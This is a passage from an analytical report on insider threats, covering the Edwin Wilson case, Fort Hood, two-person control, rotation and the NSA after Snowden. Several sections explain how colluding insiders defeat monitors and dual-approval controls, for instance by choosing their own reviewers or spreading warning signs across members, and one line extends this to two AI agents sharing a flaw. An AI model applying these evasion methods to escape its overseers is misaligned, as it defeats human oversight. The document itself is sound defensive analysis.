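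The officials had not told him that. He had asked whether a sale was legal and took their response to mean that the CIA was behind it. Wilson encouraged the mistake. He drank with serving CIA officers on Friday nights, and he took Mulcahy to the home of Theodore Shackley, one of the agency's most senior operations officers, where they discussed the military needs of Iran, Turkey and Libya. Shackley later confirmed the meeting but said he had wanted only incidental intelligence and had never authorised Wilson's work in Libya. Mulcahy went to the authorities again that autumn, this time about Libya, but prosecutors took nearly four years to bring charges.

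Wilson was tried in Houston in 1983 for shipping 20 tons of C-4 plastic explosive to Libya. He said in his defence that he had been working for the CIA. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Edwin P Wilson 84 was CIA operative* (2012) reports his explanation that the agency had wanted him to win the Libyans' trust. Prosecutors answered with a sworn statement from Charles Briggs, the CIA's executive director, that the agency had not asked Wilson for any services after he left, with one exception in 1972. The jurors asked to hear the statement again and convicted him an hour later.

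The statement was false. The CIA eventually counted 80 non-social contacts with Wilson, including almost 40 occasions between 1972 and 1978 when he had provided a service, according to the ruling that threw out the conviction (*United States v. Wilson*, Hughes, 2003). Government lawyers learned of the error within days of the verdict, debated for months whether to disclose it, and never told the trial court.

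It is still disputed whether anyone at the CIA approved the explosives. Hughes ruled that the government had knowingly used false evidence, not that Wilson had told the truth. However, the judge wrote that officials could have produced records supporting Wilson's claim that the CIA knew about the shipment and authorised it. Shackley denied the claim, and the CIA's inspector general found it hard to believe that another of Wilson's friends at the agency had knowingly signalled approval for a sale of explosive timers. The ruling left two other convictions standing, one for illegally exporting guns and the other, as The Seattle Times' *Edwin Wilson* (2004) reports, for trying to hire a killer to murder two prosecutors and several witnesses.

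Most of the public evidence is consistent with Wilson having real ties to the CIA and using them as cover for sales that nobody there had ordered. If so, checking whether he knew people at the agency would have made him look more credible, and only asking about the particular shipment could have exposed him.

### Approval that nobody writes down

Sometimes a superior has approved the act and deliberately left no record. A subordinate who objects must accuse someone powerful who can deny the conversation, and if the operation is lawful, the objection may breach secrecy. An investigator can't rely much on the subordinate's word, since someone who acted without approval would claim it too. The people who could confirm the approval may stay silent to protect their own careers.

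According to the court record in the Wilson case, as newspapers took an interest in Wilson, Shackley told a colleague that "Ed's a little hot now". He said the colleague could still use Wilson informally for introductions, but should not request clearance. Shackley was approving contact with Wilson, not arms sales to Libya. But because of instructions like this one, the CIA's files could not show what its own officers had asked Wilson to do.

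A private spy network in Afghanistan and Pakistan raised the same problem. In March 2010 the *New York Times* reported that Michael Furlong, a civilian official at the Defense Department, had hired contractors to gather intelligence on militants, using a programme meant to collect general information about the region. Some of the contractors had served in the CIA or special forces. Officials told the newspaper that some of the intelligence had gone to military units for possible use in lethal attacks, and that they weren't sure who had condoned or supervised the work. Two months later the newspaper reported that the network was still running and commanders were still using its reports.

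Furlong maintained that senior commanders had approved what he did. A Pentagon inquiry concluded later in 2010 that he had misled them about whether it was legal. He may have had unwritten approval, he may have claimed an authority he did not have, or the commanders may have approved a vague plan to gather information and never asked what it had become. Their continued use of the reports suggests that they at least tolerated the network, but only a written order setting out what the contractors could do would have shown how far the approval went.

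### Written authority, registers and confirmation

The simplest countermeasure is a rule that no one may break a security rule on spoken permission alone. A superior must then sign or refuse, and a subordinate can ask for the signature without accusing anybody. Since 1991, American law has required the president to approve each covert operation in writing. If there is no time to write the approval beforehand, it must be written down within 48 hours, but the president may not approve an operation after it has happened. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders. A signature is no protection if the superior who signs belongs to the network, so someone outside the chain of command needs to see it.

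A register of exceptions goes further by listing every current permission to depart from a rule, with the name of the person who gave it, its limits and its end date. The end date counters normalisation because whoever renews the exception has to compare it with the original rule instead of last month's practice. Repeated renewals suggest that the rule needs changing. A register also makes it harder to tolerate a practice without admitting it. Any commander at Malmstrom would have been uncomfortable recording that crews were allowed to help one another with test answers.

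The CIA had nothing like this for Wilson. In 1983 its inspector general wrote that the agency could never produce a complete list of its contacts with him. As Hughes put it, "'None' and 'Unknown' are very different answers." Briggs's statement had given a denial when the agency was uncertain.

An incomplete register of secret authorisations can make genuine claims look false. Suppose that half of all claims to secret authority are genuine, and that false claims never appear in the register. If the register holds 95% of genuine authorisations, a claim with no entry has about a 5% chance of being genuine. If it holds only 60%, the chance is about 29%, and an investigator who treats every missing entry as proof of guilt will often be wrong.

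Even a complete register is of little use to a bystander who isn't cleared to read it. An outside office with access to the register could answer the bystander's questions. If such an office had existed in 1976, Mulcahy could have asked it whether the CIA backed a particular sale, and it could have answered yes, no or unknown.

All these measures have drawbacks for secret work. Each written order gives spies and journalists another document to find, and a central register would let a single traitor expose every operation in it. The register can be split so that the outside office holds only reference numbers and dates while the unit keeps the details. This reduces the danger, but the office then has to trust the unit's description of what it approved. Paperwork also takes time, and officers in a hurry may go back to spoken instructions.

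An honest "yes" from the confirming office reveals that a secret operation exists. A hostile service could send in questions to see which ones got that answer. The office could avoid this by thanking everyone in the same words and investigating privately, but then someone in Mulcahy's position would learn nothing and might reasonably conclude that nobody had listened.

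## How divided monitoring misses a pattern

Split monitoring is oversight divided among several units, none of which sees the whole pattern. The officials who heard Kevin Mulcahy's report about Edwin Wilson could judge whether a weapons sale was legal, but only the CIA could have told Mulcahy whether Wilson was working for the agency. Large organisations often have the same problem internally. The security office keeps door records, the personnel department keeps complaints, and the IT department keeps computer logs.

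### Why organisations divide oversight

One reason monitoring is divided is the need-to-know rule, which gives people only the information their jobs require, so that a single traitor can't give away everything. Matthew Bunn discussed a failure to apply this rule in *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Chelsea Manning, an army private, could read secret cables from American diplomatic posts worldwide and leaked them. Bunn argued that Manning would have done much less damage with access only to what the job needed. The same reasoning applies to monitors, because an investigator who could read every employee's medical, financial and disciplinary records would be a dangerous insider.

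Jurisdiction also divides oversight. Amy Zegart, a political scientist on the same panel, described the FBI's 56 field offices as largely autonomous. That arrangement suited the Bureau when its work followed local priorities, but it is less suitable when evidence about one person turns up in two cities.

Dividing monitoring among units also limits what one corrupt monitor can do. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, was an FBI counterintelligence officer whose job included looking for spies. Bunn and Sagan describe how he searched the Bureau's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. If several units keep separate files, someone like Hanssen has more trouble following every inquiry or stopping one.

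### Weak signals in separate files

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 employees is misusing their access. Before anyone looks at evidence, the odds that a given employee is guilty are 1 to 999. Three units each hold one warning sign about the same man. The security office knows he visits a storeroom at odd hours, the personnel department knows about his bitter dispute over pay, and the IT department knows he copied an unusual number of files. If each sign is ten times as common among guilty employees as among innocent ones, and the signs are independent, each multiplies the odds by ten.

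| Signs considered | Odds of guilt | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| Two | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| Three | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |

A unit that sees only its own sign would be right not to open an inquiry on a 1% chance of guilt. All three units could reasonably make that decision about a man who, given all three signs together, has about a 50% chance of being guilty.

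Suppose an organisation has 10,000 employees, ten of them guilty, and each of three signs appears in half of guilty employees and 5% of innocent ones. Each unit would find its sign in about 505 people, of whom five were guilty. Few security offices could investigate that many. Pooling the records and investigating only people with two or more signs would shrink the list to about 77, still including five guilty employees. Requiring all three signs would cut the list to two or three people but miss nearly nine of the ten guilty employees.

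About 6% of the 77 would be guilty, less than the 9% in the table. The figure is lower because most of the 77 lack the third sign, and an employee is less likely to be guilty if a unit looked for a sign and did not find it.

The 50% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the signs are independent. A divorce can make an innocent person work odd hours, quarrel about pay and copy personal files before leaving. The personnel complaint may also have come from a security officer who had noticed the storeroom visits, in which case those two signs should count as one. If the second and third signs each only double the odds, because they usually share a cause with the first, all three give a 4% chance of guilt instead of 50%. An analyst therefore needs to know where each sign came from.

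A private network of employees can also spread the evidence across its members. One may have debts, another may work odd hours and a third may have edited a log, so combining each employee's records would still show only one warning sign per person. Comparing records between pairs of employees could connect these signs, but it would also produce many more false alarms.

### Monitors who rely on one another

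Giving several people the same job creates another weakness. If three monitors each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a wrong act, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But each may relax because the other two are watching. If their individual chances fall to 20%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, slightly below the 50% chance of one diligent monitor.

These figures are only an illustration, but the argument comes from *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), in which Sagan warned against the rush to hire more guards for American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Engineers add spare parts to a machine so that one can work when another fails. But people, unlike spare parts, may make less effort when they know others are doing the same job, which Sagan called social shirking.

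The harm depends on how quickly people relax as guards are added. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan by comparing several assumptions. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn suggested that each extra guard might instead multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If each guard's effectiveness is *e*, the chance that at least one of *n* guards succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*, which differs greatly across the three cases.

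| Guards | Minus 15 points per extra guard | Times 0.85 per extra guard | Times 0.95 per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the milder assumptions were more plausible, partly because so many sites employ large guard forces, which suggests that experienced managers don't expect guards to become useless in groups of six. But this is evidence only of what managers believe, and few of them have seen a real attack. Bunn acknowledged that no public data could settle the question and proposed using mock attacks to collect some. However, guards know when they are being tested, and are less likely to shirk then.

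Some experimental evidence suggests that people relax when they share a monitoring task. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with someone else doing the same job. Those who shared the job relaxed so much that the team did no better than one person alone. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people on their own, and two monitors did better than one. The laboratory task differs greatly from counterintelligence work, where a monitor may go years without seeing a real case, but the result suggests that employers can reduce shirking by giving each monitor feedback on their own performance.

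### Blind spots that every monitor shares

Diligent monitors can also all miss the same misuse. Three independent monitors who each catch half of all misuse will together miss one case in eight. But if all three read the same log, and a guilty administrator has altered it, the second and third add nothing. Testing the airmen at F.E. Warren three times as often would not have revealed their LSD use, because the standard test did not cover the drug. More generally, if 30% of misuse leaves no trace in the records that everyone checks, no number of monitors reading those records will catch more than 70%.

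Sagan calls a fault that disables every component at once a common-mode error. An extra aircraft engine helps if another engine stops, but it could also catch fire and bring down the plane. Each new guard or monitor might likewise be working for the other side. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument on a computer and found that hiring more guards eventually reduced security for this reason. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Sagan had also suggested that extra guards might encourage an organisation to take more risks, but in the simulation this alone did not make hiring backfire. The model shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but Ghaffarzadegan had to assume how infiltration rises with hiring, so it can't show how often real guard forces grow large enough for extra guards to reduce security.

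### The Fort Hood shooting

On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist acting alone, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. The Webster Commission, an independent inquiry led by former FBI and CIA director William Webster, examined what the FBI had known. It found no known ties between Hasan and any terrorist or criminal apart from eighteen messages he exchanged with Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric. The case is therefore evidence about how monitoring fails, but not about private networks.

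Hasan first wrote to Aulaqi in December 2008. The joint terrorism task force in San Diego, an FBI-led team with investigators from other agencies, was already investigating Aulaqi and read this message and a second one. Its staff worried that the writer was a military officer. In January 2009 they sent a lead, a request to look into the matter, to the task force in Washington, where Hasan worked. A supervisor there took nearly fifty days to read and assign it. The Defense Department investigator who received it, on loan to the task force, left it unread for another ninety days and then completed his assessment in four hours.

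San Diego's staff read sixteen more messages as they came in, fourteen from Hasan and two from Aulaqi, but never connected them with the lead they had sent. According to Mother Jones' *Internal Documents Reveal How the FBI Blew Fort Hood*, the FBI's database did not automatically link messages from the same sender. The Washington officer did not know the database existed. He reported to San Diego that Hasan's messages were "to date unanswered", although Aulaqi had replied twice in February and San Diego's staff had read both replies.

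According to the Commission, the San Diego office read Hasan's later messages, but nobody searched for everything he had sent and considered it together. The Washington office expected San Diego to forward any important new messages, and San Diego assumed that Washington had searched the database. Other accounts simplify this. Bunn and Sagan wrote that each office thought the other was monitoring the later messages when neither was, and Zegart wrote that nobody knew the messages were there.

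San Diego's staff objected to Washington's assessment because Washington had not interviewed Hasan or spoken to his commanders. Washington offered to look again if San Diego asked for something specific. The San Diego agent knew the Washington supervisor but didn't want to seem heavy-handed, so he asked a Defense Department investigator in his own office to call the one in Washington. The two investigators had never met. Neither office did anything more, and the Commission concluded that each had believed the other was responsible.

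The Army's evidence was scattered too. The Washington officer could see Hasan's electronic personnel file, which held six almost entirely positive evaluations and a recent promotion. He could not see the local files, in which supervisors had ranked Hasan in the bottom quarter and recorded that he was on probation. Commands destroyed those local files when an officer moved on. Zegart found the official evaluations a poor guide to most officers, because the Army used them to decide promotions and the forms had little room for warnings. The officer who assigned Hasan to Fort Hood told a colleague there, "You're getting our worst." The Army had only 83% of the medical officers it needed.

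Zegart argues that the task forces also shared a blind spot, because both were looking for a crime and Hasan had not yet committed one. The Washington officer came from a service that mainly investigated fraud and waste. In his experience criminals hid their identities, so he found it reassuring that Hasan used his real name. The task forces were meant to combine different kinds of expertise, but the officer the Pentagon had lent the FBI thought much as an FBI agent would.

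The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee concluded that the attack could have been prevented. The Washington supervisor said afterwards that he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the messages. That would probably have led to an interview with Hasan, but what would have followed is less clear. San Diego's staff had marked most of the later messages as of no interest, and the messages look more alarming to someone who knows about the shooting. Several of Hasan's colleagues had heard him defend suicide bombing, and two had called him a "ticking time bomb", but the Army never disciplined him. Sharing files more widely would not have made his superiors willing to act.

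### Cells, owners and identifiers

A central analysis cell is a small team that receives warning signs from every unit and combines them by person. It must receive signs that look too weak to act on, because these become informative only when combined. If units choose what to send, they will probably hold back the weak signs. The FBI had a national task force at headquarters that was supposed to coordinate the local ones, but according to Zegart it did not hear of the Hasan inquiry until after the shooting. Units should therefore send agreed types of warning sign automatically.

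Naming one owner for each case addresses the problem of monitors relying on one another. The Webster Commission recommended written rules on who is responsible for a lead sent from one office to another and how to settle disputes between the offices. In a response published by the Department of Justice, the FBI accepted the principles behind all 18 of the Commission's recommendations. An owner also needs a deadline and a list of minimum checks. In September 2009 the FBI sent its offices a list of checks that would have had the Washington officer search the message database, but it did not take effect until 15 November, ten days after the shooting.

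An overworked or disloyal owner can bury a case without anyone noticing. The Commission suspected that the Washington squad was overburdened but could not tell how much this contributed to the delay. A second person should be able to see which cases are open, how old they are and who closed the others.

Shared identifiers let a computer link an employee's door badge, personnel file and login. Without them, an analyst must match names by hand and may misread another unit's abbreviations. San Diego's staff misinterpreted "Comm Officer" in a military record, a mistake the Washington officer had seen others make. Identifiers can also create false suspicion if the system merges two people who each have one warning sign into a single record with both signs. Shared administrator accounts cause similar confusion, as do contractors who have badges but no personnel file.

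None of these measures removes a shared blind spot. A cell that combines six flattering evaluations will produce a flattering summary. Somebody has to use a different source, such as colleagues, instead of rereading the file. Bunn and Sagan also recommend a "red team" that tries to think like a thief, and suggest that it work out how several insiders could defeat the system together.

### A central cell as a target

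Pooling records brings back the dangers that division was meant to limit. In the example of 10,000 employees, about 1,430 would have at least one warning sign. A foreign intelligence service that stole these records would learn which employees had debts, grievances or personal troubles, and could choose whom to recruit. A member of a private network who worked in the cell could find out whether investigators suspected his friends, as Hanssen tried to do for himself, or delete a warning sign before anyone combined it with others.

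More than 99% of the people on that list would be innocent. Many would have given the information for another purpose, such as getting medical help or settling a complaint. If employees learn that a visit to the company doctor may count against them, some will stop going, which harms them and removes a source of warnings.

To balance privacy against investigation, the FBI requires its agents to use the least intrusive method that can reliably get the information they need, and lets them use a more intrusive one if doubts remain. The Washington officers cited this rule as a reason not to interview Hasan, since an interview might have damaged his career. The Commission thought they had misapplied it, because checking his records had not settled whether he was a threat. A privacy rule for a central cell should therefore state what justifies moving to a more intrusive method, so that cautious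 staff don't treat the rule as a ban on such methods.

One compromise is for units to send warning signs under code numbers while a separate office keeps the list of names. If the cell could ask for a name only after two signs had appeared, it would identify about 77 people in the example instead of 1,430. Someone outside both offices could review a log of every search, which would help expose a captured monitor. The protection is weaker in a small unit, where a job title and a shift may be enough to identify someone. The office with the names also becomes a target. Deleting old signs would limit the damage from a theft, but it would also hide slow changes. By Zegart's account, Hasan's radicalisation took six years, and the Army had thrown away some of the files that might have shown it.

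## Controls that require two or more people

Besides monitoring for planned or ongoing misuse, an organisation can arrange its work so that nobody can use the most dangerous kinds of access alone. Two-person control, separation of duties and *k*-of-*n* approval all do this. A lone insider can then succeed only by finding an accomplice or a colleague who isn't paying attention, so the protection depends on how hard either is to find.

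### How the controls work

Under two-person control, a sensitive act needs two authorised people, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. For example, two technicians each hold one of the two keys to a vault of nuclear material, so neither can open it alone. They go in together, check the container they remove against a written order, and lock up together. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, revised in 2020, adds conditions that probably matter more than the two locks. Both people need an unobstructed view of the material and of each other. Both also need enough technical training to recognise a wrong procedure, so a guard who doesn't understand what a chemist is doing can't serve as the second person. Finally, they need a way to report a wrong procedure in time for guards to stop a theft.

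Glenn Souther, a US Navy photographer who spied for the Soviet Union, worked in the 1980s as a reservist at a top-secret Navy facility that had no two-person rule and kept no record of when employees came and went. According to Camp and Williams, he came in at unusual hours and read material unrelated to his job. They think a two-person rule could have helped.

Separation of duties divides a process so that no one person can both carry out an act and approve or conceal it. The people involved don't have to be in the same room. At a vault, one employee might authorise the removal of a container, another remove it, and someone from a different department count what remains. The IAEA recommends dividing areas, information and time in the same way, for example by letting employees into a critical area only during their own shifts.

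System administrators need both two-person control and separation of duties. Suppose an administrator has to copy a personnel database to a new server. Under two-person control, he puts the exact command in a request, and the system picks a colleague to check it against a work order and approve or refuse it. If the colleague approves, the system runs only that command. For separation of duties, the system also sends a record to a log that a different team keeps and neither administrator can edit.

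The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists separation of duties and approval by two people as distinct controls in its current catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. It calls two-person approval "dual authorization" and suggests rotating the people who give it, to reduce the risk of collusion. Under separation of duties, it advises that the staff who manage access rights should not manage the audit records.

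An organisation that requires two people in the server room still needs controls on commands. The IAEA warns that an insider with privileged access might compromise several physically separate systems remotely and at the same time.

*k*-of-*n* approval requires agreement from at least *k* of *n* key holders. A company might split the key that signs its software among five executives so that any three can use it. Work can continue when somebody is ill or loses their share of the key, but a dishonest holder also has more possible accomplices. The table assumes that each holder has a 2% chance of being willing to collude and a 90% chance of being reachable when needed, independently of the others.

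| Rule | Chance that enough holders would collude | Chance that enough holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 81% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 99% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 73% |

A 2-of-5 rule is nearly ten times as likely as a 2-of-2 rule to include enough people willing to collude, because any of ten pairs would be enough. A 3-of-5 rule is safer than a 2-of-2 rule and far less likely to hold up work. It also makes obstruction harder, because three holders would have to refuse approval to block an urgent repair, whereas one can block it under a 2-of-2 rule.

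### Who chooses the partner

These percentages assume that the key holders are chosen at random. Suppose 1,000 employees work in pairs and 20 of them (2%) would collude. If a computer assigns the pairs at random, the chance that both members of a pair would collude is about 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Among 500 pairs, the expected number of such pairs is 0.2, so usually there will be none.

If employees choose their own partners instead, and the 20 willing people all find one another, they form ten corrupt pairs, or 2% of the total. That is fifty times as many as in the previous case, with the same staff and the same rule.

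If a share *p* of the staff would collude, random assignment makes about *p*² of the pairs corrupt. Letting staff choose their partners can make that share as high as *p*, or up to 1/*p* times as many corrupt pairs. If vetting cut *p* from 2% to 1%, this maximum ratio would rise from 50 to 100. An organisation that trusts its vetting therefore still has good reason to control who works with whom.

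Willing insiders are unlikely to find one another so efficiently, because anyone they approach might report them. But even a little sorting has a large effect. If only one in ten of them can arrange to work with another, and chance assigns everyone else, the share of corrupt pairs rises from 0.04% to about 0.23%. Two friends can undo random assignment if they are allowed to swap shifts freely, and so can an administrator who is allowed to choose his own reviewer. The administrator doesn't need an accomplice if one colleague approves every request within seconds.

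Random assignment also makes recruitment riskier for the insider. An insider who sounds out a randomly assigned partner has a 98% chance of approaching someone unwilling, whereas one who can choose his partner can pick an old friend who has kept his secrets before.

The calculation is too optimistic when people willing to collude are concentrated in one unit. If a quarter of a small team would collude, about 6% of random pairs within the team would consist of two such people. At Malmstrom, where the Air Force implicated nearly half of the launch officers in exam cheating, both officers would have been implicated in about 23% of random pairs. Pairing people from different units would help, as long as each understood the other's work.

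### Rotation and compulsory leave

Partners assigned by a computer may still work together for years if the assignments never change. The IAEA cautions that the two-person rule works only if the partners don't become complacent, for example through long friendship, and it tells managers to rotate teams whenever possible. Its stated concern is complacency, but rotation also interrupts the gradual exchange of favours that can lead colleagues to collude.

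A less obvious drawback of rotation is that it gives corrupt staff more chances to be paired with each other. In the organisation of 1,000, a single random draw has about a 17% chance of producing at least one corrupt pair. If the computer draws new pairs every day for 250 working days, it will produce about 48 corrupt pairings, each lasting one day. Whether rotation is better than fixed pairs depends on how long the misuse takes. Someone who steals a little at a time needs a partner who will ignore the thefts for months, and daily rotation makes that very unlikely. Rotation is less effective against a theft that takes one shift, because at least one pair of willing people will almost certainly work together at some point, though they may not recognise each other as willing.

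Conspirators who already know each other can wait until they are paired. If 1,000 people are paired at random each day, two particular people will work together about once every four years. In a pool of 20 they will do so about once a month, and in a pool of six about once a week. Few people are usually qualified to work in a nuclear vault or administer a sensitive database, so random pairing gives the weakest protection where access is most dangerous. Announcing the pairs only at the start of each shift helps, because conspirators can't prepare for a known date.

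A larger pool of partners would also help, but each partner must know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, so the employer would have to train more people and give them access. This is in tension with the IAEA's advice to keep the number of people with access to the minimum necessary. A newcomer may also miss something that a long-standing partner would find odd. For a system that only a few people understand, a reasonable compromise is to leave the specialist in place and rotate the person who checks the work.

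Compulsory leave requires an employee to stay away for a continuous period, such as two weeks, while somebody else does the job. It works against misuse that needs constant attention, such as altering a record every day to hide a shortage. At the Elektrokhimpribor plant in Russia, the conspirators took 5–10% of an isotope solution and diluted the rest to avoid detection, according to Camp and Williams. An honest replacement who tested the solution might have discovered the loss.

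The person covering for an employee on leave could also be an accomplice. In a team of ten with three conspirators, a teammate chosen at random to cover for one of them has a 2-in-9 chance of being another. If all three take leave at different times in a year, the chance that accomplices cover every absence is about 1%. But if employees arrange their own cover, the three can cover for one another.

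Leave does nothing about a theft that is already complete. It also removes a specialist for two weeks, and if nobody else can restart a failed system, his manager will be tempted to ring him and restore his access. If that happens, the employer loses the benefit of the leave, although it has learned that it depends on one person to restart the system.

### When the second person does not look

With random assignment, inattention is probably a bigger danger than collusion. In the example, about 20 pairs will have one willing and one honest member. If each willing person attempts one wrong act and honest partners miss one in ten, about two attempts will succeed, which is ten times the expected number of corrupt pairs. If honest partners miss half, about ten will succeed. That equals the number of corrupt pairs when willing people choose their own partners, although the honest partners would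 also catch about ten people.

Reviewers find it hard to stay attentive. An administrator who has approved thousands of routine requests without seeing a bad one may stop reading them. Checking a friend's work can also feel like an insult. Bunn and Sagan list friendship, union solidarity and family ties among the reasons staff neglect security rules. They add that security procedures take time away from work more likely to bring a promotion.

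Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee, stole highly enriched uranium in 1992 by taking small quantities while his colleagues were out of the room, according to Camp and Williams. If one employee can reach the material alone, a second person protects it only while in the room. A lock that takes two people to open would also protect it when one of them is away.

An employer can check for careless approval by occasionally sending reviewers a harmless request that is plainly wrong. Telling each reviewer how they did should also reduce shirking, as individual feedback did in the laboratory study of shared monitoring. Limiting how many requests one person may approve in an hour would make it harder to approve requests without reading them.

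Staff shortages cause a different failure. If a site schedules exactly two people for each of three daily shifts, and each person is absent 5% of the time, at least one will be missing from about 10% of shifts, or roughly two a week. The supervisor must then stop the work or let one person do it alone. If he keeps letting people work alone, everyone will learn that the rule does not apply when someone is absent.

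Bunn saw the effect of a predictable exemption from a different kind of control at a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s. Staff had to pass two radiation detectors on the way to and from a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday, work in the building next door released enough radiation to set off the more sensitive detector, so staff turned it off that day. Every insider knew this and could have planned a theft for a Thursday.

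A reserve of trained staff reduces the need for exemptions from these controls, and most vault openings can wait until a second person is available. For emergencies that need immediate action, an organisation could let one person act alone if doing so sets off an alarm and somebody from another unit reviews the act the same day.

### When both people are coerced or willing

In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault would open only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves, allegedly linked to the Provisional Irish Republican Army, arrived at the managers' homes dressed as policemen. They kidnapped both families and forced the managers to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager, Chris Ward, with taking part willingly and staging his family's kidnapping. He denied it, and a court acquitted him in 2008.

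The 0.04% figure is correct only if each person's willingness is independent of the other's. Coercion breaks that independence, because a gang that can threaten one manager's family can probably threaten the other's too. Vetting doesn't help against coercion, since both managers may be completely loyal. Any other weakness that two approvers share also breaks independence, including a flaw common to two AI agents.

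The thieves had to know which two managers to threaten. Choosing the pair at random shortly before the vault opens would make this harder, and so would requiring a third key holder in another city. A duress code, which appears to work normally but alerts the police, lets a coerced employee call for help, though he may not dare to use it while the thieves hold his family. The IAEA recommends awareness programmes that encourage staff to report intimidation, but these are more useful against gradual blackmail than against a sudden kidnapping.

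The two guards who killed Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, acted together for a different reason. In June 1984 her government carried out an operation against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. She and her family then received death threats, and the authorities sent extra guards to her residence. The officer in charge of her security later said they had concentrated on an attack from outside and had not foreseen one from within the house. Other officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because she thought she could not do so and still claim to be secular. On 31 October she was shot dead by Beant Singh, a long-serving guard and her personal favourite, and Satwant Singh, a recent arrival.

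Adding guards did little to protect Indira Gandhi from two of her Sikh bodyguards, whom the army's assault on the Golden Temple in June 1984 had probably turned against her. One of them, Beant Singh, had been loyal for years, until weeks before the assassination, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018). His record was therefore poor evidence of what he would do after the assault. Moving every Sikh guard to other duties would have treated loyal men as suspects, and Gandhi had a serious political objection to it.

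Pairing each guard with someone from a different unit would have avoided judging anyone by religion, but a colleague has almost no time to stop an armed guard who is standing next to the person he protects. Two-person control works better for actions that a lock or computer can block until both people agree.

Separation of duties fails when a conspiracy includes someone responsible for each duty. The group at Elektrokhimpribor included the deputy head of finance as well as production staff. Someone in production could take the material, and someone in finance could help hide the sale.

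The IAEA acknowledges the danger of collusion but offers limited help. Its guidance on compartmentalisation is meant to make it unlikely that a single insider has enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a malicious act. It suggests testing defences against imagined conspiracies where appropriate, but adds that this is difficult because insiders can combine in many ways. A site with 200 insiders has 19,900 possible pairs. The IAEA therefore suggests that evaluating the measures that help prevent collusion, such as compartmentalisation and surveillance, may be a good approach.

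Testing each measure separately is practical, but two particular employees could still defeat them all even if each measure passed its own test. A security team could keep the check manageable by comparing jobs instead of people. Twelve kinds of job make only 66 pairs of different jobs, and the team could ask whether people in each pair of jobs could together remove material and hide the loss. The effort seems worthwhile, since Bunn and Sagan's 2018 guide cites a Sandia study of major heists in which insider conspiracies were more common than single insiders.

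### The NSA's controls after Snowden

Edward Snowden was a system administrator at the US National Security Agency (NSA) whose tasks included watching for security weaknesses. Bunn and Sagan note that he arranged a transfer to a site in Hawaii that had not yet installed software to monitor unusual activity. By the Pentagon's count, he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

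In June 2013 the NSA began 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives to tighten its controls, and two years later it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. Congress asked for an audit, which the Department of Defense Inspector General reported in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was secret until the Pentagon released a redacted version in June 2017 in response to a freedom-of-information request (Government Executive, 2017). The auditors visited four sites and examined seven initiatives that they thought presented a higher risk.

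| Initiative | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Create tiers of administrator access | Implemented |
| Count the system administrators | Implemented |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
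| Reduce the number of staff who may move data on removable media | Not effectively implemented |

At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside the controlled rooms. The NSA also had no guidance on managing the keys. Even when two people entered a room correctly, the only safeguard against either of them touching the machines might therefore be that the other was watching.

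The NSA's attempt to reduce privileged access went worse. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that before the leak the agency did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet they no longer had. They revoked some users' access, made them reapply, and treated the number who did so as a reduction, without a reliable earlier figure for comparison. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had cut the number of system administrators, but the number of privileged users, a broader group, rose steadily once people began to reapply. The count matters for two-person control because an employer can't tell who is able to act alone unless it knows who has access.

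According to the auditors, the NSA's deputy chief information officer told them that the agency was "more concerned with taking an action than assessing specific risks". The NSA objected to that sentence, saying that it had moved urgently after a serious breach, that its layered defences had significantly reduced the risk, and that no single measure could remove it. The auditors accepted that the NSA had acted under pressure but left the sentence in. The audit shows what kinds of failure occurred better than how widespread they were, because the four sites were not chosen as a statistical sample and most of the numbers are redacted. In 2018 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centres and equipment rooms.

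## Finding coordinated activity in records

If one employee files a dishonest request and an accomplice approves it, the record looks the same as an honest one. The collusion may show only across many records, such as when the same two people keep approving each other's requests. Software can search for such patterns, but most of it looks for individuals who behave oddly. Members of a group can make one another's behaviour look normal.

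### Comparing people with their past and their peers

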